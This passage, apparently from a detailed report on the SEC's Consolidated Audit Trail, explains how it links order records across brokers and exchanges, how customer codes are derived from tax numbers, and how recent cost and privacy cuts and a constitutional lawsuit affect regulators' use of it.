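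The first problem was duplicates. If a broker and an exchange both report the same order to buy 1,000 shares and nobody can tell that it is the same order, the book appears to contain 2,000 shares of demand. The second problem was that the staff could not reliably sequence events from different sources. The number of shares waiting at any moment depends on which orders have already arrived, traded or been cancelled.

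In the end they built the books from four commercial data sets covering the Nasdaq, NYSE, NYSE Arca and BATS exchanges. The data sets held more than 5.3 billion records in total, so testing even a small change to the method took a lot of computer time. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of that day's orders and trades. They found that buying interest disappeared in the E-Mini before it did in the stocks of the S&P 500, and that share prices fell faster as buying interest disappeared.

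The SEC and SROs had to act while staff were still working out what had happened, and they quickly introduced a trial of circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move. Even the finished reconstruction left out about a tenth of the activity, and the existing audit trails could not provide accurate order books for the alternative trading systems. Exchange order books also do not show which customers were behind the orders, so finding out who had withdrawn was a separate and harder task.

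The SEC later said that a consolidated audit trail would probably have made the analysis much faster. This is convincing for stocks, because the staff spent most of their time on problems that such a trail is meant to solve. But the central finding was about the order of events between stocks and futures, and the SEC's rule doesn't cover futures, so regulators would still have had to line up data from two agencies.

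### MIDAS and the limits of market feeds

In 2013 the SEC began using the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), a permanent tool for the kind of data it had gathered after the crash. MIDAS collects the public feeds of trades and best quotes, and the more detailed feeds that exchanges sell to traders. The detailed feeds show when orders on an exchange's book appear, change, trade or disappear. SEC staff can use them to study a sudden price move without waiting for exchanges and brokers to answer requests.

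In the layering example, an analyst using MIDAS could see the false buy orders, the sale and the cancellations, but could not tell from the feeds that one person was responsible for all of them. The analyst also could not see hidden orders, orders waiting in most alternative trading systems, or anything that happened before an order reached the exchange. MIDAS is well suited to studying how markets behave and can help the SEC decide where to look for misconduct, but the SEC has to get the names and the earlier history elsewhere.

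### Rule 613, from proposal to adoption

The SEC proposed Rule 613 on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. It had been asking the public about better cross-market trails since 2003, so the crash strengthened an existing case. The rule required the SROs to write a joint plan for a database and set out what the plan had to include, such as a code for each customer that would be the same at every broker.

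Of the 64 comment letters, 13 supported the proposal, 36 supported it with changes, and two opposed it. The requested changes were substantial, and the SEC accepted many of them.

| | Proposed in 2010 | Adopted in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of order events | In real time | By 8 a.m. on the next trading day |
| Order identifier | One code for the order's whole life | One code, or several that can be linked |
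| Data format | The same for every firm | Flexible, if regulators receive uniform data |
| Time stamps | Milliseconds | Milliseconds, or finer if the firm's systems use them |
| Deadline for the SROs' plan | 90 days | 270 days |
| Small brokers start reporting | Within two years | Within three years |

A single order code would have solved the problem of 7731 and 40218. But brokers pointed out that they often split and combine orders, and SIFMA worried that a code passed from firm to firm could reveal where an order came from. Several commenters preferred the OATS method, in which each firm uses its own code and adds a route identifier. The SEC allowed this but warned that links in OATS had not always been reliable, and the SROs would have to show that their method worked.

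The millisecond minimum for time stamps drew opposing objections. Endace, a technology company, said milliseconds were too coarse because many exchanges already executed orders faster than that. FIF, the industry group, replied in effect that such precision was pointless when computers' clocks drift apart. The SEC kept the minimum and told the SROs to set a limit on drift. Even when clocks differ slightly, fine time stamps put the events within any one system in the right order.

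Dropping real-time reporting was the biggest change. In 2010 the SEC had argued that faster data would let regulators catch manipulation close to when it happened, and that acting quickly could help them freeze and recover the profits. Brokers, along with FINRA and several exchanges that would be among the data's users, questioned whether real-time reporting was appropriate and what it would cost. The SEC had estimated that building the system would cost about $4 billion, largely because it assumed that real-time collection in a single format would mean starting from scratch. With next-day reports and flexible formats, the SROs could consider building on existing systems. Firms may report early, but the SROs' plan can't require them to report before 8 a.m.

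Experience with OATS also suggests that real-time reports would have been less useful than they sound. FINRA needed days to find errors and match records between firms, and a stream of unlinked reports would have had the same gaps as the old trails. Most investigations and market reconstructions concern past events anyway.

The SEC adopted the Consolidated Audit Trail rule on 11 July 2012 by three votes to two, and the dissenters objected to the changes from the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on SEC Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* (2012), issued on behalf of more than 250 organizations, called the rule disappointing.

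Faster settlement has since strengthened their argument somewhat. In 2012 trades typically settled three days after execution, so the SEC could receive a report the next morning and still have some time to seek a freeze before a manipulator could withdraw the money. Trades now settle on the next business day, which is also the day the reports are due.

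## How the Consolidated Audit Trail links an order's history

The SEC approved the SROs' joint plan for the database, the CAT National Market System (NMS) Plan, in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in five phases. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, once it judged the new data accurate and reliable enough. In July 2024, the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was complete. A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, runs the system as the Plan Processor, the contractor that collects and links the reports.

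### What the CAT covers

According to the SEC's 2026 concept release, the CAT covers exchange-listed stocks, listed options and over-the-counter stocks. Every exchange, FINRA, and every broker-dealer that belongs to FINRA or an exchange must report to it. This closes the main gaps in OATS, which FINRA notes received no data directly from the exchanges.

The CAT does not cover bonds, futures, or sales of new shares in primary offerings. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would change who controls the system, but firms would keep reporting substantially the same data, according to Legis1.

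Each report describes one event, such as the receipt, routing or cancellation of an order, much as in OATS. It includes what the plan calls the order's "material terms": the symbol, the side, the price, the size (including any part hidden from the market), the order type, how long the order stays open, whether a sale is short, and any special handling instructions. The broker also gives its own code for the account. The CAT links that code to a CAT Customer ID (CCID), which identifies the same customer at every broker.

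### The daisy chain

Rule 613 allowed two kinds of order identifier, and the SROs chose separate codes for each firm, joined by shared keys as in OATS. The plan calls this a "daisy chain approach". The Plan Processor matches the keys link by link and then gives every record in the chain the same CAT-Order-ID.

The processor creates the CAT-Order-ID only after the firms have reported, so firms never pass it along with the order. This resolves SIFMA's objection to a single code.

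In this example, a customer asks broker A to buy 10,000 shares at $20.05 or less. The broker splits the order between exchanges X and Y, which fill part of it, and half a minute later the customer cancels the rest. The identifiers below are invented and simplified. The real fields are in documents such as the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2023).

| Record | Time | Reporter | Event | Own order ID | Key that joins it to another record |
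|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | A | Receives order to buy 10,000 | A1 | |
| 2 | 10:00:00.120 | A | Creates smaller order for 6,000 | A1-1 | Parent A1 |
| 3 | 10:00:00.120 | A | Creates smaller order for 4,000 | A1-2 | Parent A1 |
| 4 | 10:00:00.125 | A | Sends 6,000 to X | A1-1 | Route R61 |
| 5 | 10:00:00.127 | X | Receives 6,000 from A | X88 | Route R61 |
| 6 | 10:00:00.130 | A | Sends 4,000 to Y | A1-2 | Route R62 |
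| 7 | 10:00:00.132 | Y | Receives 4,000 from A | Y35 | Route R62 |
| 8 | 10:00:00.200 | X | Executes 5,000 at $20.04 | X88 | |
| 9 | 10:00:00.310 | Y | Executes 1,500 at $20.05 | Y35 | |
| 10 | 10:00:30.000 | A | Customer cancels remaining 3,500 | A1 | |
| 11 | 10:00:30.004 | X | Cancels 1,000 | X88 | |
| 12 | 10:00:30.006 | Y | Cancels 2,500 | Y35 | |

The processor can join these records in three steps.

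1. It joins the broker's own records. The parent field shows that A1-1 and A1-2 came from A1.
2. It joins the broker to the exchanges. R61 appears in records 4 and 5, so A1-1 and X88 are the same order. R62 does the same for A1-2 and Y35.
3. It joins each exchange's later records to the order it received. X88 brings in records 8 and 11, and Y35 brings in records 9 and 12.

All twelve records then get one CAT-Order-ID, say C500. An analyst who searches for C500 finds that the customer bought 6,500 shares at an average of just over $20.04 and cancelled 3,500, which together account for all 10,000 shares in the order.

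### What a wrong key costs

Suppose a fault in broker A's software writes R26 instead of R62 in record 6, while exchange Y still reports R62. The processor can't match A's record of sending the order with Y's record of receiving it, so records 7, 9 and 12 drop out of C500.

The analyst now finds 5,000 shares bought and 3,500 cancelled, which leaves 1,500 unexplained. Exchange Y's records show a 4,000-share order from broker A but not the customer behind it. If the customer was a spoofer and the order at Y was the false one, a search for that customer's orders would miss the exchange's record of the cancellation. Anyone adding up demand for the stock at ten o'clock might also count the 4,000 shares twice, once from A's report and once from Y's, the mistake SEC staff struggled to avoid after the 2010 crash.

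All twelve records are still in the database. An analyst who suspects a problem can match them by stock, size and time, which is easy for a thinly traded stock but slow when there are many trades. The mismatch also leaves two records without a match, so the processor can tell broker A to fix its report.

A fault in the parent field is harder to detect. If A leaves "Parent A1" out of record 3, every route key still matches and the exchanges' reports show no errors, but the 4,000 shares can no longer be linked to the customer. Only A knows how it split the order, so no other firm's records could reveal the omission.

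### The timetable

The deadlines count trading days from the trade date, T, and all times are Eastern.

| Deadline | For a Monday trade | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Tuesday | Firms and exchanges send in their reports |
| T+1, noon | Tuesday | The processor completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Wednesday | Regulators can see the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Thursday | Firms' corrections are due |
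| T+6, 8 a.m. | The next Tuesday | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

The trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m. for brokers and from midnight to midnight for exchanges. If a broker sends an order to an exchange at 5 p.m. on Monday, the exchange must report it by Tuesday morning, but the broker has until Wednesday morning. The exchange's record can therefore go unmatched for a day even though neither has made a mistake.

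Regulators used to get a first version of the links much sooner. The plan originally required an interim CAT-Order-ID by noon on T+1, and in 2023 the SEC moved this to 9 p.m. In March 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* ended the daily interim version. SEC and SRO staff can still request an interim version for particular dates. If they ask before 4 a.m. on T+2, they should generally have it by 9 p.m. that day, and otherwise within 14 hours. Each run costs an estimated $8,000 to $12,000.

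The SROs had proposed that only senior SEC officials could make these requests, and said they did not need interim links themselves. The SEC also allowed authorized SRO staff to make the requests, in case they needed to later. After a crash like the one in 2010, regulators could have linked stock and option records within about two days instead of months.

The linked records are not available for ordinary surveillance until T+6. That is still faster than OATS, whose data the SEC says were not available until T+8. But trades settle on T+1, five trading days before the linked records arrive.

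The SROs have also suggested a shorter correction period. Brokers would be notified of linkage errors only twice, at 8 a.m. on T+2 and T+3. They could still send corrections later, but the processor would mark them as late and would not report whether they had fixed the errors. FIF, the industry group, passed on brokers' concerns that this would raise their compliance risks and make the data less accurate. The concern about accuracy seems right, because broker A in the example might correct R26 to R63 and never learn that the link was still broken.

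### Time stamps and clocks

Rule 613 requires time stamps to the millisecond or finer, but since 2016 the SEC has accepted time stamps to the second for events that people handle manually, such as an order taken by telephone.

The plan approved in 2016 let exchanges' clocks differ from the national standard time by up to 0.1 milliseconds. Brokers' clocks could differ by up to 50 milliseconds, or by up to a second if the firm used them only for manual orders. Two exchanges' clocks could therefore be at most 0.2 milliseconds apart, but two brokers' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart.

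In the earlier example, a fast clock reversed the order of a spoofer's sale and her cancellations 50 milliseconds later. The CAT's limit on clock error at exchanges is tight enough that the exchanges' records would show these events in the right order.

Brokers' records are less dependable over such short intervals. Suppose broker A's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast. Record 6 would then show A sending the order to Y at 10:00:00.180, although Y received it at 10:00:00.132. The route key still joins the two records, which is a good reason to link by keys and not by time. But an investigator can't tell from the CAT which of two brokers acted first if their time stamps are 30 milliseconds apart, and many trading programs react in far less time than that.

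### Reports from both sides

When an order passes between two firms, the CAT generally requires both to report it. This two-sided reporting exposed the R26 error. It also makes it riskier for a broker to leave out an order that it sent to an exchange, because the exchange's report would have no match. As with OATS, there is no such protection for an order that never leaves the broker.

Many trading firms think the second report is unnecessary. The Principal Traders Group has urged the SEC to stop collecting duplicate reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges, and the market maker Citadel Securities wants the CAT to rely on data from exchanges and trade reporting facilities where possible. An exchange's report of what happened on its own market is probably more accurate than a broker's, so regulators would often lose little by dropping the broker's report. But they could no longer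 notice when the exchange is wrong, and they would still need something from the broker to connect the exchange's order to a customer. The SEC asked in its concept release whether one-sided reporting would be materially less accurate.

The SEC has already dropped the requirement for a second report for one kind of data, port settings. Firms connect to exchanges and other venues through ports, and they can set a port to apply an instruction to every order that passes through it, such as not to trade against the firm's other orders. The instruction doesn't appear in the order message, and the sender may have no record of it for a particular order.

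In 2023 the SEC excused brokers from reporting six such instructions when they sent orders to exchanges. In January 2026 it extended the exemption to all port settings, including those at alternative trading systems and other brokers. The firm that receives the order must still report the setting. The SEC reasoned that getting accurate reports from senders would require a costly industry-wide effort. SIFMA and the Principal Traders Group say that the plan never required these reports. If an exchange records the wrong setting, there will be no broker's report to check it against.

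Some mismatches may come from how brokers assemble their reports. In 2023 SIFMA and FIF said that two-sided reporting might have worked better if firms had drawn their reports from the systems that send orders in FIX, the industry's standard message format. Many reports come instead from later "ticket" systems, which may not hold exactly what the firm sent. FINRA CAT accepts several formats and converts them, which SEC staff say can cause problems later in interpreting the data. The SEC is now asking whether everyone should report in FIX or another common standard.

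### Orders that combine several customers

The worked example splits one order into two. Brokers also combine several customers' orders into one, which the plan calls a representative order. If three customers want to buy 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 shares of the same stock, the broker can send a single order for 10,000 to an exchange and then divide the purchased shares among them.

The plan requires a link from each customer's order to the combined one. This is easy if the broker uses one system to record and trade orders. But many firms record customers' orders in an order management system and trade through a separate execution management system, and the two may not be directly connected. In January 2026 the SEC excused these firms from linking the orders until January 2028, because the industry had not worked out how to report some of these arrangements.

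The links matter in a front-running case. Suppose the broker also buys 1,000 shares for itself at about the same time. An investigator needs to know which customers' orders the broker was holding and when it started to fill them. Without the links, the CAT would show three customer orders, one order for 10,000 shares at an exchange, and later reports of how the broker allocated the shares. The investigator could probably match these by size and time. But if the broker had combined forty orders over an afternoon and filled them in pieces, the investigator would have to ask the broker for its records, much as with the old audit trails.

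The account codes can also be vague. If a broker's employee makes decisions for several clients and places a combined order before an account number is available, the firm may report a code for the employee's group or another entity. The order report itself then doesn't identify any of the clients.

### Spoken quotes and unaccepted offers

Some options exchanges still have trading floors, where brokers and market makers call out orders and quotes. If a market maker shouts that she will pay $2.10 for 100 contracts and nobody sells to her, her bid may leave no electronic trace. A regulator who later checks whether a customer got the best price on the floor can't see the bids and offers the broker turned down.

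The SROs asked the SEC to exempt this floor activity permanently, and they also dispute that the plan covers it. In June 2025 the SEC exempted the activity only until 31 July 2030, because the SROs had not shown that a permanent exemption was necessary or appropriate. It found the cost argument unconvincing because commenters had included the cost of recording telephone and other conversations away from the floor, and had assumed that each floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee just for CAT reporting. The SEC also noted that floor traders already carry handheld devices and that exchange rules already require them to enter much of the information electronically.

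The SEC granted more relief for electronic requests for quotes. Suppose a fund asks five dealers for a price on a large block of shares, and all five replies need a further step from the dealer before a trade can happen. Since January 2026, nobody has had to report these replies, and the exemption has no end date. The SEC said regulators would still see any order that followed and led to a trade. That is enough to study the trade itself, but the four losing replies would be the best evidence of whether the winning price was good, and investigators will have to get them from the firms.

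### How much data, and how many errors

The plan approved in 2016 forecast that the CAT would take in 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is more than ten times the forecast and averages about 611 billion events per trading day.

Much of the growth comes from options. A single stock can have hundreds of them, at different prices and expiry dates, and market makers update their quotes on many of these whenever the stock moves. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion options quotes a day on the public feed in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

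At this scale, even a very low error rate means a lot of errors. The 2016 plan set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. If 0.1% of the events reported in 2024 had been wrong, that would have been about 611 million faulty records a day, more than twice the number of events that OATS received in total. The SEC is now asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate and, if so, how to calculate it. A rate based on the processor's checks would count only the errors those checks can find. They catch mismatched keys, for example, but can miss a wrong value every time if nobody else fills in that field.

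Between June 2020 and June 2023, Goldman Sachs made errors of this sort in the data it sent the CAT on 36.6 billion stock order events, or roughly 48 million per trading day. *FINRA Fines Goldman $1.4M Over Faulty CAT Data Reports* (Corso, 2025) reported that the firm agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.45 million to settle FINRA's claims. Many orders never lead to a trade, so Reuters was wrong to call these events trades.

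The cause was faulty code in the firm's reporting software. AltsWire's *Goldman Sachs Fined $1.45 Million for Billions of Misreported Trades* says the software mislabelled fields such as counterparty instructions and customer display flags. A display flag shows whether a customer has told the broker to hide all or part of an order from the market. An exchange doesn't see the customer's instruction, so its own report would not reveal the mistake. The orders could still link correctly, but an investigator who asked why Goldman had hidden a customer's order might have been misled by the flag in the CAT.

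FINRA also faulted Goldman Sachs's supervision of its reporting, according to FX News Group's *FINRA censures, fines Goldman Sachs for alleged rule violations*. The settlement also covered a separate technology failure in late 2021 that led Goldman to report millions of trades inaccurately and about 98,000 that it should not have reported.

Even if the whole fine were for the CAT errors, it would come to about four cents per thousand events. That is unlikely to worry a large bank, although repairing the software and answering FINRA's questions may cost much more. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the case was still the largest of the 35 trade reporting cases that FINRA brought in 2025, which together produced about $5.9 million in fines.

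### What the cuts removed

The growth in data made the CAT far more expensive than the SEC had expected, and since late 2024 the SEC has let the SROs process and store less of it. FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* lists the changes the SEC approved in March 2026, some of which the SEC had already allowed by a temporary order in September 2025. As of April 2026, the SROs had not finished making the changes.

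| Change | First allowed | What regulators lose |
|---|---|---|
| No links for options market makers' quotes | December 2024 | Automatic tracing from a quote to the trade it led to |
| No links between orders and public market data | September 2025 | A ready comparison of an order with the best prices at the time |
| Interim links only on request | September 2025 | A routine early view of whole orders |
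| Less re-processing of late records | September 2025 | Some complete chains, when a firm reports late |
| Fewer functions in the online query tool | September 2025 | Some quick searches |
| No reports of messages that exchanges reject | March 2026 | The exchange's own record of orders it turned away |
| Raw data at 8 a.m. on T+2 instead of noon on T+1 | March 2026 | 20 hours |
| Linked data on T+6 instead of T+5 | March 2026 | One trading day |

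Most of these losses look manageable. Regulators can pay for interim links when they need them, and a day's delay matters in few investigations. Regulators can still compare orders with public quotes, but their own staff or software must now join the two.

The missing links for options quotes are more serious, because false quotes can mislead other traders just as false orders can. Regulators still have the quotes, and the processor still checks that the files are readable. But staff have to do their own matching to connect a market maker's quote to its later trades, using the largest and fastest-moving part of the data.

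They also have to do it quickly, because the SROs may now delete those quotes after six months. The plan originally required the CAT to keep its data searchable for six years.

| Data | Limit in September 2025 | Limit from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most CAT data | Delete after five years | Delete after three years |
| Options market makers' quotes | Delete after one year | Delete after six months |
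| Public options quotes | Delete after five years | Delete after six months |
| Interim versions of processed data | Delete after 15 days | Delete after 15 days |

The three-year limit probably hinders investigators more than any of the other cuts. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it may still be able to bring a case after the CAT no longer holds the evidence. Blue sheets can fill part of the gap because brokers must keep some of the underlying records for six years, but blue sheets contain only executed trades. For older cancelled orders, staff would have to ask each firm for whatever records it still had and join them by hand.

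A three-year limit would also have affected the Goldman case. By the settlement in May 2025, the SROs could have deleted everything from before May 2022, including the data for nearly two of the three years in which the firm's reports were wrong.

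## Identifying customers and protecting the data

The CAT Customer ID (CCID) is a code that shows regulators which orders come from the same customer, which even perfect links between an order's records can't do. If a spoofer sends false buy orders through broker A and sells the same stock through broker B, regulators need the CCID to see that one person was behind both. The SROs have called the CCID one of the CAT's critical innovations.

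To give a customer the same code at every broker, the CAT must start from an identifier that every broker has and that is unique to that customer. For individuals in the United States, the obvious choice is the tax number, usually a Social Security number (SSN). The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 therefore required brokers to report SSNs, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and account numbers. Regulators would have had the identities and the stock and options trades of millions of investors in one system, though in separate databases. This led to a dispute over privacy, and SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, opposed collecting personal data from the start.

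### How a tax number becomes a code

The SROs worked with security experts from SIFMA's member firms to develop a method that keeps SSNs out of the CAT, and the SEC allowed it in 2020. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) made the method permanent and describes how it works.

1. The broker's software turns the SSN into an interim value, the transformed identifier (TID). The broker sends the TID to the CAT separately from its other customer information and keeps the SSN to itself.
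2. An isolated database, the CCID Subsystem, checks whether the TID already has a CCID. If it doesn't, the subsystem transforms the TID again to create one.
3. The subsystem passes the CCID to the customer database, which links it to the broker's own code for the account.
4. Each day the Plan Processor uses these links to add the CCID to the customer's order records.

Say the spoofer's account code is K5 at broker A and P9 at broker B. Both brokers transform the same SSN and send the same TID, so both accounts get the same CCID, say 5512. A search for 5512 finds the false orders and the sale together, even though neither broker knows about the other account.

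| | Tax number | TID | CCID | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Yes | Yes | No | Its own customers' |
| CCID Subsystem | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Customer database | No | No | Yes | None |
| Trading data | No | No | Yes | All brokers' |

### What the code protects against

A thief who copied the trading data would find millions of codes but no SSNs or names. The second transformation also protects against brokers' employees. An employee can work out a client's TID from her SSN but can't work out her CCID from the TID, so the employee couldn't use stolen trading data to look up the client's trading at other firms.

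The TIDs are easier to attack. There are only a billion possible SSNs, and FIF, the industry group, says anyone could run the standard formula on all of them to make a "rainbow table" showing which SSN produces each TID. A modern graphics card can do the calculations in about a second. Adding a secret value to the formula wouldn't help much, because every broker would need to know it to produce matching TIDs.

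FIF asked the SROs to stop keeping TIDs in their current form once they had created the CCIDs. The SROs replied that without stored TIDs the subsystem couldn't recognize a returning customer, so each report would produce a new CCID, even for the same account. That is true of the present design, but if the subsystem used a secret key that always turned the same TID into the same CCID, it wouldn't need to store the TID, and the key could stay in one place.

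The SEC sided with the SROs. It noted that only a few approved Plan Processor staff can get into the subsystem, and only temporarily, to fix operational problems. But in the same order it observed that the processor can "trivially" work out the TIDs of all valid SSNs, which is useful for checking brokers' reports. A thief could do the same calculation and easily reverse the first transformation, so the main protection for the SSNs is the security of the subsystem.

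The CCID also gives little protection against someone who already knows one of a person's trades. Company directors, for example, must publicly report trades in their own company's shares. If a director reports buying 12,300 shares at $20.04 on a certain day, a thief with the trading data could look for that purchase and use its CCID to find all her other trades. The NYSE correctly told the SEC that CCIDs contain no personally identifiable information, but its conclusion that they therefore pose no privacy risk doesn't follow.

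### When one person has two codes

The method works less well for foreign customers because they have no single number that every broker uses. A customer might give one broker a foreign passport number and another a permanent resident number. The brokers then send different TIDs, and the customer gets two CCIDs. If the spoofer in the example had done this, a search for 5512 would find the false orders but not the sale.

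The SROs tell brokers which document to use when a customer has several, which should make it less common for one person to get two codes. The CAT flags foreign customers' trades, but the flag doesn't show when two codes belong to the same person. Regulators used to find these cases by comparing names, addresses and birth years, but they are losing those fields. The Plan Processor also can't check foreign ID numbers the way it checks SSNs, because there are too many kinds.

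Mistakes can also happen with US customers. If a broker's clerk swaps two digits of an SSN, the result may be another valid number, and the processor's checks would generally miss the error. One customer could then have two codes, or two customers could share one. SEC staff don't routinely come across such errors, and the SEC infers from this that they are rare. This is fairly weak evidence, since the SEC also says that a full search would be prohibitively complex and costly and might still miss some.

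### The retreat from personal data

The SEC gave up the personal data in stages.

| Date | What the SEC decided | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Brokers must report names, addresses, dates of birth, tax numbers and account numbers | Individual customers |
| March 2020 | Brokers need not report tax numbers, account numbers or full dates of birth, but must still report birth years | Individuals |
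| February 2025 | Brokers may stop reporting names, addresses and birth years | US individuals |
| January 2026 | The CAT stops collecting names, addresses and birth years, and the SROs must delete or block access to those it has | All customers, including foreigners and companies |

In 2025 the SEC said it had changed its view because criminals had become more sophisticated and regulators could get names from brokers fairly efficiently when they needed them. The exemption was optional, and by September 2025 about 12% of customer records contained dummy values instead of real details. Many brokers kept reporting, so the database was still worth stealing. But it became less reliable for regulators, who couldn't tell which entries were out of date.

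The January 2026 order solved this problem by ending the collection for everyone. It also removed companies' names and employer identification numbers. Brokers had to report those numbers in plain text, and because the numbers have nine digits, like SSNs, a broker could enter a person's SSN by mistake.

Removing company names affects most of the market, since legal entities accounted for 89% of the dollar value of stock trading in the second quarter of 2025, by the SEC's rough count. The SEC said regulators could instead identify them by the legal entity identifier, an international code for companies, or by the large trader number. But of the roughly 4.24 million US legal entities in the customer database, fewer than 1% had a legal entity identifier. In March 2026, two months after relying on the large trader numbers, the SEC approved removing them from the CAT too. Regulators who already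 know a company's employer number can still use it to find the CCID.

The order also covers people who can trade in someone else's account, such as advisers and spouses. Some firms had reported only these people's names, because they hadn't collected the details needed to create a TID. The SROs must now delete those names or block access to them. Unless the firm supplies a TID, the CAT may then have no record of who controlled the trading.

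In the SROs' outline schedule, regulators can no longer see the personal data after about three months, and the Plan Processor deletes the old data nine to twelve months after it has moved the rest to a new system. Permanent removal takes another two or three months. The SEC said in April 2026 that the SROs were still making the changes, so some of the old data will probably survive into 2027.

### From a code to a name, and back

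Regulators with the right permission could once look up the name behind a CCID in the customer database. Now they have to ask a broker:

1. They search for the CCID to find the customer's accounts and the brokers that hold them.
2. They choose one of those brokers and ask who owns the account. They don't need to ask the others, because the name should be the same.
3. The broker replies. If the request goes through electronic blue sheets, it generally has ten business days.

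If the staff wait for the CAT's linked data, which arrive six trading days after the trade, they may not have a name until just over three weeks after the trade. That is too late to freeze a manipulator's profits, but it matters less in an investigation that will last a year. The SEC said that in its staff's experience the difference in time can be material but generally doesn't materially impede examinations and investigations. FINRA and the SROs that run the CAT agreed. Their view deserves some weight because they use the data, though the SROs also expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

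Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the change. It argued that identifying customers was one of the CAT's fundamental purposes and that the SEC would find it harder to catch lawbreakers quickly. Investigators often have to contact brokers anyway, to confirm that the CAT data are complete or to learn about activity the CAT does not cover. But they could sometimes close a case early using the CAT alone, and will now be able to do so less often.

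Finding a customer's code (CCID) from a name is harder. Suppose somebody tells the SEC that John Smith bought shares after his sister told him about a merger. With names in the CAT, staff could search for him, narrow the results by address and see his trades. Without names, they need to know either his SSN, which they can still enter to find his CCID, or which broker he uses. If they know neither, they may have to send requests to many brokers, most of which don't have him as a customer. The SEC accepts that this may be impractical, so regulators may drop some inquiries they would once have pursued.

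Asking brokers to identify customers also creates a security problem, because blue sheets carry SSNs in plain text alongside the trades. FIF said a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of SSNs, and that it knew of no controls requiring regulators to encrypt them in storage. Stealing one response would still expose far fewer people than stealing the CAT's old customer database, so the change probably reduces the worst possible loss. But more SSNs now travel between brokers and regulators.

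FIF and SIFMA both want a replacement that would let a regulator send an account code and receive only the customer's details. FIF wants FINRA to run it separately from the CAT, while SIFMA suggested sending encrypted replies through the CAT. According to the SEC, FINRA was considering in March 2026 how to build such a system. The system looks like the most useful next step for privacy, because regulators would no longer need to collect a large file of trades and SSNs to learn one customer's name.

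### Is the CAT a search without a warrant?

The remaining dispute is about the trading records themselves. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government often needs a warrant based on specific suspicion before it searches. The CAT collects everybody's orders before anyone suspects wrongdoing. SIFMA's members pointed out that once a regulator connects a person with a CCID, it can keep following that person's trading even if it finds no wrongdoing. It can also see trades unrelated to its reason for asking.

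Two investors, Erik Davidson and John Restivo, and a think tank, the National Center for Public Policy Research, sued over this in a Texas federal court in April 2024. The case was then *Davidson v. Gensler* and is now *Davidson v. Atkins*, after a change of SEC chairman. Their lawyers' statement, the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), sets out the main claims:

- Congress never authorized the CAT.
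- It seizes private financial data without due process, which breaches the Fourth and Fifth Amendments.
- It forces people to reveal how they invest or donate their stock, which breaches their First Amendment freedoms of expression and association.

The SROs may now delete most CAT data after three years, so the lawyers' further claim that regulators can access the data forever is an overstatement. Still, three years of someone's trading is a detailed record.

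The SEC says the CAT is within its authority and doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment. Even without the CAT, the agency could inspect brokers' records without suspecting anyone. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their banks kept about them. If the same reasoning applies to brokers, collecting the records in one place may not count as a search of the customer.

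More recent cases have made that argument less secure. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, police had obtained data on the locations of cellphone users. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court held this was a search, which generally requires a warrant. The Court relied on its earlier *Carpenter* ruling, which had stressed that phone location records cover everyone, including people nobody is investigating, and let police look back in time (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

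Both points apply to the CAT, and the plaintiffs argue that its collection is even worse. But phone records can show where a person sleeps, prays and sees a doctor, while the CAT shows trades in a regulated market and no longer collects names. The outcome may depend on whether a court thinks a lasting code for each investor is more like a phone's location history or a bank's records.

No court had answered that question in this case by July 2026. The plaintiffs had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the CAT while the case continued. In July 2024 the SEC and Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC (2024), the company the SROs use to run the system, asked the judge to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs replied in August with *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Motions to Dismiss and Reply Brief* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2024).

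A year later Judge Alan Albright paused the case at the SEC's request. The SEC had argued that its review of the CAT might make the privacy and cost complaints moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Wins Pause in Case Challenging Market Surveillance Tool* (2025). The pause ran until 15 January 2026, which was also the SEC's deadline to report the results of its review, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025). The SEC then won another six months over the plaintiffs' objections. In July 2026 it asked for a third pause, which the plaintiffs opposed on 22 July, arguing that no SEC reform could fix the constitutional problem. The CAT has kept collecting data throughout.

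### A large target with many users

The SEC said it removed personal details from the CAT mainly to protect customers if the data were stolen, which may worry even people who accept that regulators should have the data. A criminal who knows a customer's name, address and birth year might impersonate her to a broker, or pose as the broker to defraud her. As evidence that the danger was growing, the SEC cited complaints to the FBI about internet crime, which rose from 351,937 in 2018 to 800,944 in 2022. But complaints about personal data breaches rose much less, from 50,642 to 58,859. Better Markets also pointed out that criminals can steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that it could at least remove the risk that the CAT itself created, which seems fair.

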